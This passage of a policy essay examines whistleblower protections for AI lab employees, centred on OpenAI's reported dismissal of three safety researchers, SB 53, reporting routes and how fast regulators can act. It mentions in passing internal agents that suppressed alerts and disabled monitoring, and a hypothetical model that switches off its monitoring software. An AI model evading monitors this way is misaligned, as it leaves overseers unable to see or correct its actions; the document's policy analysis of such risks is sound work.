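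In their letter, the lawmakers cited a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The executives replied that testing had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August.

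If the *Times* report is accurate, employees had taken a warning about monitoring to the people who could act on it, and those people chose speed. That complicates OpenAI's account of the attack as partly a failure to pass information along. Protection from dismissal wouldn't have changed that choice, though it might have made the employees more willing to take the warning elsewhere.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack and the company's safety practices. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not retaliation law, so the case won't decide whether OpenAI treated the researchers lawfully. To show that the danger is urgent, Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control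 in the very near term". Expert opinion can therefore help an official who already has powers to investigate.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If that's true, employees who know which documents to ask for could help him. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively and that Bonta is singling it out for a problem every major AI company has, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

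No lawsuit by the three researchers seems to have become public by December. They may have started private arbitration or settled, or they may still be deciding what to do.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR. Instead the company said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Later that month it announced a pilot project in which METR and Redwood researchers had assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Anthropic had just agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", and told its own employees to share information with them, except for certain categories such as model architectures.

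Anthropic's exception covers the kind of secret OpenAI suspected its researchers of revealing. If OpenAI had a similar rule, the outcome of the dispute would depend on whether anyone had told Greenblatt about the design of a model. An employee without such a rule could honestly believe that a conversation was part of his job while the security team considered it a leak.

OpenAI has also come closer to the researchers' view of the underlying problem. In November, Brockman said reading a model's chain of thought may become less effective as models do more work without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. This suggests the three researchers were right about the danger, though it doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed them.

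### Whether SB 53 would protect them

California's SB 53 had been in force for nine months when OpenAI dismissed the researchers. They would probably struggle to win a case under the law, even if everything they have said publicly is true.

SB 53 covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak and Balesni almost certainly qualified, because they studied how to detect misaligned models and helped investigate a real loss of control. Wang probably did too, because she worked on safety cases, which are assessments of catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that as a programme manager she organised this work but wasn't responsible for it. That argument looks weak because she co-led the programme.

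Belief in a qualifying danger is probably the hardest requirement to meet. The employees needed reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had broken California's frontier AI law, or that a catastrophic risk from its work posed a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. Korbak says he had warned for months that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. OpenAI could argue that this was a general worry about the direction of research, shared by its own chief scientist, and not a report of a specific danger.

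Korbak could answer that he was describing the loss of one of the best tools for stopping an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and that a larger attack could do more than $1 billion in damage. His position would be stronger if he had reported particular behaviour. For example, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A researcher who had told a manager about that in September could have cited a much more specific concern.

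A report that OpenAI had broken the law by ignoring its published safety framework would have been easier to defend, but the three haven't publicly said they made such a report.

Balesni says he raised the issue with his managers, a board member and a senior executive, and Korbak also raised concerns internally. SB 53's permitted recipients include people with authority over the employee but not outside evaluators, so messages to METR, Redwood or Greenblatt don't count.

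Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him because of how he talked to METR. If the company told a court that this was its only reason, the admission would embarrass it but might also help its defence, because talking to METR isn't a protected report. The letter of 8 October can't help the researchers either, because they wrote it after OpenAI had dismissed them.

To prove causation, the dismissed employees would have to show that their internal warnings more likely than not contributed to their dismissals. In their favour, OpenAI dismissed three outspoken people at once and gave them little explanation. But they had been outspoken for months, and the company acted only after a newspaper article and a leak investigation. Many other employees had also called for caution. In posts collected by thezvi, Korbak himself had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that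 he was allowed to say so.

If the case reached the employer's defence, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the researchers anyway. The vague statement of 9 October wouldn't be enough. The company would have to produce the policy, the messages and proof that someone had broken the rules. Disappearing messages would be weak evidence by themselves. Korbak says that people throughout Silicon Valley use them as a basic security precaution, and a deleted message could have been innocent or damning.

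Several facts that aren't public could change the answer:

| Unknown fact | Would help the researchers | Would help OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Which law governs their contracts | California's | Another state's or country's |
| What they told managers before the dismissals | A specific danger or a broken safety promise | General worries about future designs |
| What they sent to Greenblatt | Only material OpenAI had cleared | Details of a secret model design |
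| What executives wrote while deciding | Complaints about safety advocacy | Discussion of the leak alone |
| How OpenAI treated others who broke the same rules | They kept their jobs | It dismissed them too |
| The further "breach of trust" | Minor, or an afterthought | Serious and well documented |

An employee has to win every step of a whistleblower claim, so even a promising case can be likely to fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lawyer puts Korbak's chances at 90% on being a covered employee, 40% on the danger, 95% on the recipient, 50% on causation and 60% on defeating OpenAI's defence. If the steps were independent, which they aren't really, his overall chance would be about 10%. An email in which he had reported a broken safety promise might raise the 40% to 90%, and the overall chance to about 23%.

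OpenAI's own policy on raising concerns would easily cover Korbak's internal warnings, but he may not be able to enforce it in court, and it wouldn't excuse a real leak.

Grassley's federal bill would make the danger easier to establish, but it wouldn't add METR to the list of recipients. If lawmakers want outside evaluators to provide some of the warnings that now depend on whistleblowers, they should protect employees who answer the evaluators' questions.

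### What dismissals do to the people who stay

Korbak told the *Journal* that some former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. Wang worries that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI says that its staff debate safety every day, often in highly critical terms.

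The evidence on both sides is weak. Korbak and Wang report what unnamed people told them, and they want OpenAI to look bad or at least to change. The company's statement came from research leaders, and a frightened employee would be especially unlikely to confide in them. Thezvi noticed that current OpenAI staff had said nothing publicly about the dismissals. They may have been afraid, known too little to comment, or thought the company was right.

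OpenAI's actions can deter other employees even if they were fair. Suppose the company has proof that one of the three sent a secret design to an outsider. Colleagues who haven't seen the proof will still avoid anything that resembles what they heard he was doing, including legitimate conversations with METR. Clear rules and a specific explanation could limit this effect, but an explanation works only if the offence was serious. Thezvi argues that OpenAI looked worse when Aschenbrenner revealed exactly what it had accused him of.

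An employee's estimate of her risk also depends heavily on whom she compares herself with. OpenAI has dismissed at least one of the 394 employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", or about 0.25%. If she would lose $1.5 million in unvested equity along with her job, the expected cost is $3,750, and she may decide that signing is worth it. But suppose ten OpenAI employees regularly discussed misaligned models with outside evaluators, and Korbak and Balesni were two of them. An employee who compared herself with that group would see a 20% risk, with an expected cost of $300,000. The dismissals might therefore silence the people who deal with evaluators while hardly affecting who signs petitions.

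The cases fit this pattern to some extent. Leike, Coxon, Hubinger and hundreds of signatories gave opinions, and none of them is publicly known to have lost a job for it. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Korbak, Balesni and Wang after investigating how information had left the company or who had seen it. Companies that tolerate criticism but punish leaks would act this way, but so would companies that use leaks as a pretext for removing critics who hold evidence. Either way, employees will learn that it is safer to give opinions than to disclose facts, although outsiders most need the facts.

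Counting the employees who speak out doesn't measure deterrence, because deterred employees stay silent. Warnings increased in 2026, but there was also far more to warn about, so a dismissal could have silenced half of the employees who would otherwise have spoken while the total still rose. The known cases are probably unusual, since employees who accept a settlement and leave quietly don't appear among them.

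Comparing companies before and after the dismissals would provide better evidence. Suppose OpenAI's staff raised 20 safety concerns per 1,000 employees in September and 10 in November, while the rate at Anthropic fell from 20 to 18. The extra drop of eight would suggest that something at OpenAI had discouraged people from raising concerns, especially if more of the remaining reports were anonymous. Evaluators inside both companies could also record how many employees refuse to talk to them or ask for a lawyer first. OpenAI could collect most of these figures itself, and if its staff are as unafraid as it says, publishing them would be the easiest way to show it.

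## What happens after a report, and whether it can be in time

An employee who reports a danger needs somebody to act on it. Her company can check the report and stop the danger, but its managers may not want to. Outside the company, no American body combines the skill to check her claim, the power to stop the company, and a deadline for doing either.

An employee who reports a danger may have to wait for a competent person to examine it and decide what to do. If the company punishes her for reporting, she may also have to wait to get her job or her money back. Whistleblower laws mostly deal with the punishment. The U.S. Senate text of Grassley's bill would let her go to court if the Labor Department hasn't decided her retaliation case within 180 days. But the officials who receive her warning would have no deadline for examining it and no duty to investigate, so she could win double back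 pay without anyone checking whether she was right.

### One report, from the managers to the newspaper

Suppose a safety evaluator at a large developer in San Francisco finds that a model the company uses only for its own research sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. The model hasn't hurt anyone. Her managers think a fix is coming and keep using the model.

| Who receives the report | Can they check it? | Can they stop the company? | Where it may stall |
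|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Yes | Yes, the same day | Managers prefer speed |
| California's attorney general | With expert help and company records | Through a court | Finding experts, getting documents |
| Federal AI testing centre | If the company gives it access | No | No access, or White House pressure |
| Congress | With subpoenas and outside experts | By passing a law | Disputes over documents and committees |
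| A newspaper | Partly, with other sources | No | Confirming the story |

A company that receives an employee's report has the model, the records and the people who understand them. California's SB 53 requires it to update the employee monthly and its directors quarterly, but sets no deadline for a decision. If the *New York Times* is right about the warnings before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's executives heard a similar concern and decided that testing had to move quickly.

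She could go to the attorney general on the same day. The Institute for Law & AI warns that he has no clear mandate to intervene in a danger when no law has been broken, and that the state's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. This case might be easier than most, because a model's deceptively getting round its developer's controls can count as a critical safety incident before anyone is injured, if it materially increases catastrophic risk. If the company hadn't told the state within 15 days of discovering such an incident, the attorney general would have a breach to pursue.

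His office would also have to understand the evidence. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, write that California's government has almost no AI expertise, though the attorney general had announced plans to hire an expert. They cite a survey by AIWI in which every respondent from a frontier AI company had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. They don't give the number of respondents, so this result could come from a handful of people.

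Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI 118 days after the company accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, which gives some idea of how quickly he can act. That attack was already public. Filing a suit doesn't make a company stop anything, but in an urgent case he could ask a judge for an early order. If the court accepts his argument, public nuisance law may also let him act against dangers that no AI statute forbids.

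The federal body with the most relevant skills is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department division that tests advanced models. It is poorly equipped to receive a warning. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that CAISSI had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said the administration had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Critics feared that the White House might soften the center's findings to suit the industry, while others thought the move could bring it more influence and money.

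CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the US AI testing centre to the White House because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. A House committee had advanced a bill in June to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That might make the centre more stable, but stability alone wouldn't give it the power to stop a model.

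SB 53 protects the evaluator if she reports to a "federal authority", which probably includes CAISI. Grassley's bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement and Congress, and CAISI, as a testing centre, is arguably none of those. An employee who reports to CAISI, whose officials are the most likely to understand her, could therefore lose the bill's protection.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured tests. The evaluator's company uses its model only internally, so the department couldn't act on her report under the bill.

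Congress can demand documents and question executives under oath. Its new Democratic leaders have promised to use those powers, and more than two dozen House members have formed a caucus that plans to investigate AI incidents quickly, using contacts in industry and intelligence. The evaluator might get a meeting within days. But a company can contest a subpoena for months. Lau and colleagues also report that some incoming committee leaders, to protect their own jurisdictions, were lobbying against a special panel on AI.

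A newspaper can publish faster than any of these bodies can finish an investigation. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, and within about three weeks she testified to the Senate. Yet senators were still blocking a bill to protect children online five years later. Publicity can draw political attention to a danger within days and may embarrass a company into acting, as it did with OpenAI's exit agreements, but it can't force a company to switch off a model.

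### How far AI could advance during the delay

If AI time horizons double at a steady rate, they grow by a factor of 2^(delay / doubling time) while someone waits for a decision. With a doubling time of four months, or about 122 days, they grow by a factor of 2^(30/122), or about 1.2, during a 30-day delay. The next column uses METR's faster estimate of 89 days.

| Delay | Growth if horizons double every 122 days | Growth if they double every 89 days |
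|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 90 days | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 180 days | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |

Suppose the evaluator's model has a 16-hour horizon when she reports it. On the slower trend, the company's best model would have a horizon of about 44 hours 180 days later. By the time investigators finished a careful report on the original model, the company might already be using a considerably more capable one.

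The calculation shows only how quickly an investigation could become out of date. Time horizons don't measure danger. A model that completes longer software tasks isn't necessarily better at designing pathogens or more inclined to deceive its developers, and safeguards may improve during the same months. The trend could also stop, and METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours.

The right deadline also depends on the danger. If the company plans to release the pathogen model on Friday, a week's delay is too long even if AI progress has stopped. But if a model isn't yet capable enough to cause serious harm, three months may be fine. The formula is most useful when the danger grows with general capability, as it might with a model that resists monitoring.

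To finish an investigation before AI time horizons grow by more than a fifth, an agency would have about 56 days if horizons doubled every seven months, 32 days if they doubled every four months, and 23 days at METR's faster rate.

### What other industries show

Evidence from other industries suggests that insiders' tips help investigators but insiders often get little protection. Most of this evidence concerns fraud, where an investigator can eventually establish whether somebody lied.

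*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light, more than either the SEC or auditors did. Of the employees the researchers could identify, 82% said they lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

Tips also seem to speed up enforcement. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) found that regulators started proceedings sooner in cases that involved employee whistleblowers than in cases that didn't. This doesn't prove that whistleblowers caused the difference, because insiders may be more likely to come forward when the evidence is already good.

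Luskin (2025) writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblower tips accounted for about 70% of the money the US government recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023, or nearly $53 billion. This is good evidence that tips are valuable, but not that they come early. Under fraud law, whistleblowers also receive a share of what the government recovers, so the figure may be weak evidence about people who expect no reward.

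Claims of retaliation have a much worse record. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly analysed more than 700 decisions from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the initial investigation and 6.5% before administrative judges. Some of these claims were presumably weak, and employers may have settled the strongest ones. Many others failed because the employee worked for a subsidiary, a gap Congress later closed. A modern AI law might do better, but these win rates would not reassure an employee who fears retaliation.

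Cases can also last for years. The Swiss bank UBS dismissed Trevor Murray, an analyst, in 2012 after he complained that colleagues were pressing him to skew his research. A jury found for him in 2017, the Supreme Court ruled in his favour on a legal question in 2024, and an appeals court threw out the verdict for a second time in 2025. Cases that reach the Supreme Court are unusually slow, but even a two-year case would end long after the AI model it concerned had changed.

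Nuclear power is a closer comparison because the danger is physical and technical. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer, began objecting to how the Millstone plant in Connecticut moved hot fuel into its storage pool. His managers resisted, and when he went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission he learned that its staff had known about the practice for years. The case became a national story only when TIME put him on its cover in March 1996. The Commission was slow even though it had inspectors at the plant, experts on its staff and the power to shut reactors, so an AI regulator with the same advantages could be slow too.

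Aviation's confidential reporting system may be the best model for speed. NASA has run it since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report hazards to NASA, whose analysts aim to screen each report within three working days and remove the names before sharing it. Pilots who promptly report an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty. NASA can alert the regulator but can't ground an aircraft, and it doesn't verify each report. The system is good at spotting patterns among thousands of small mistakes, but somebody would still need to investigate a single alarming result at an AI company.

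### Checking a claim that might be wrong

A recipient with too few experts can be overwhelmed by honest mistakes. Suppose an office receives 100 reports, of which five are about real dangers and the rest are honest mistakes, and one expert needs ten working days to check each report fully. Three experts would need about 333 working days, well over a year, to check them all.

They could first spend a day screening each report. If the screening kept 90% of the real dangers and only 20% of the false alarms, about 24 reports would need a full check, and the whole job would take about 112 working days. But they would discard, on average, one real danger for every 200 reports. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why an office's staffing affects its speed as much as any deadline does.

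The work needed to check a claim depends on the kind of danger. To test the pathogen claim, an investigator needs the exact version of the model, the questions the tester asked, and a biologist who can judge whether the answers would help more than a textbook or a web search. She may also need to repeat the test with the company's safeguards switched on. If the model is already on sale, she could do some of this without the company's help.

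A claim that a model is evading its monitors is harder to check. The investigator needs records of what the model did, details of the monitoring software, and probably access to the model itself to see whether the behaviour recurs. In *AI 2027*, an ordinary customer account would not have been enough to run the tests that raised suspicions about Agent-4. Loss of control is one of the most serious dangers an employee could report, and the need for this access makes it one of the hardest for an outsider to confirm.

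Officials also need access quickly, before the company replaces the model or deletes records. The evaluator could help by giving them the date of the test, the model version and the names of the relevant documents. They could then ask for specific evidence, and the evaluator would not have to copy any of it.

Expertise doesn't help if nobody performs the decisive check. The SEC received six substantial complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment business before his fraud collapsed in 2008, according to its inspector general. Its staff examined him several times but never confirmed with an independent party that he had made the trades he claimed. The SEC had the power to seek that confirmation, and doing so would have exposed him.

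If the evidence is still ambiguous after a good investigation, officials have to decide whether to restrict the model while they learn more. Suppose a two-week pause would cost the company $100 million and might prevent $1 billion in damage. On expected costs alone, the pause would be worthwhile if the chance of preventing that damage was above 10%. But a court might want much stronger evidence before ordering a pause, and a company that expected every ambiguous result to cause one might run fewer tests. The pause should therefore be short, and officials should know in advance what result would end it.

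### If the government classifies the work

Everything above assumes that the evaluator can lawfully tell officials what she knows. If the government classified a frontier AI project, most of the reporting routes would close. California's attorney general couldn't receive the details unless he and his staff had the right clearances and permission. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful federal activity. Telling a newspaper could be a crime under the Espionage Act, with up to ten years in prison for each offence. Courts have not allowed defendants to argue that publication served the public interest. In 2018 a judge sentenced Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor, to more than five years in prison for sending a news site a single classified report.

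The main alternative is the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, which lets employees and contractors of intelligence agencies take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. If these deadlines are met, this is faster than any route open to an ordinary AI employee. At a four-month doubling time, horizons would grow by only about 13% in those 21 days.

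This process has stalled before a complaint reached Congress. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found it urgent and credible after 14 days, but the acting Director of National Intelligence didn't pass it to the congressional intelligence committees within the next seven. Justice Department lawyers had concluded that the law didn't apply because the call wasn't an intelligence activity under the director's authority. The committees received the complaint 44 days after the officer filed it, when the dispute was already public.

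The same argument could block a warning about AI, because a secret AGI project run by the Energy Department or a private company might not count as an intelligence activity, however dangerous it was. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also has a conflict of interest. He heads the Super Intelligence Force that coordinates the administration's AI strategy, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He could be responsible for sending Congress a complaint about a project he was helping to promote.

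Federal law forbids intelligence agencies from punishing people, including by revoking their security clearances, for reports made through approved channels. But the employee has to pursue most of her case inside the executive branch. Since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have generally declined to review the merits of clearance decisions. Someone who loses her clearance immediately loses access to the work, so a company wouldn't need to dismiss her to stop her from observing the model.

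The Constitution protects what members of Congress say in official proceedings. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record. A senator could reveal an AI danger the same way, but colleagues could remove her from the committee that gave her access, so this is a last resort for her as well as for the employee.

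Classification would also restrict outside help. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful model before release, extendable by another 30. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model. This would prevent endless delays but also reward a company for cooperating slowly, unless the clock stopped while officials waited for documents.

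### Ways to speed up the response

Putting an employee back in her job while her case continues would shorten the wait for a remedy. Gitau and colleagues want courts to be able to order this, and note that federal mining law already offers something similar. But a company might then have to keep sharing model weights and secrets with someone it has good reason to distrust. A judge could order the company to pay her without restoring her access, but then she couldn't continue watching the model.

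An expert government recipient would do more to speed up the investigation. The Institute for Law & AI proposes a hotline or office experienced in handling secret AI information securely. If it had skilled staff and the power to demand access, the evaluator could make one report instead of guessing which of several bodies to tell. The main drawback is the expense. At the median pay that Anthropic's engineers report, CAISSI's entire $10 million budget would cover about 18 of them, with nothing left for computers. A single office is also easier for a hostile administration to control, so employees should keep the right to go to Congress or a state.

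Financial awards could persuade more people to report, but they are poorly suited to urgent dangers. The SEC pays between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in successful cases over $1 million, usually years after the tip. If a danger broke no law, there would be no penalty to share. Even 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would be $300,000, about half a year's pay for that typical Anthropic engineer. Awards that grow with the damage could also tempt someone to delay reporting until the damage is greater. Congress could pay for useful warnings directly, but an official would then have to estimate the cost of a disaster that never happened.

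Direct contact with evaluators may be the fastest option. If METR already had access to the company's records, the employee could raise her concern in the morning and a qualified person could start checking it that afternoon. The law would have to protect her for doing this, which neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill clearly does. Direct contact also increases the risk of leaks, and an evaluator can't order the company to stop. Written rules like those the three dismissed OpenAI researchers wanted would reduce the risk of leaks, and a duty to send unresolved concerns to a government office would give the evaluator's findings some force.

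Lawmakers could also give recipients a deadline. An office might have 14 days to decide whether a report was credible, as intelligence inspectors general do, and another seven to demand evidence, refer the case or tell the employee why it was closing the case. A short deadline could encourage superficial answers, especially from an office with three experts and 100 reports. Still, an employee who received a poor answer after 21 days would at least know to take her warning elsewhere.
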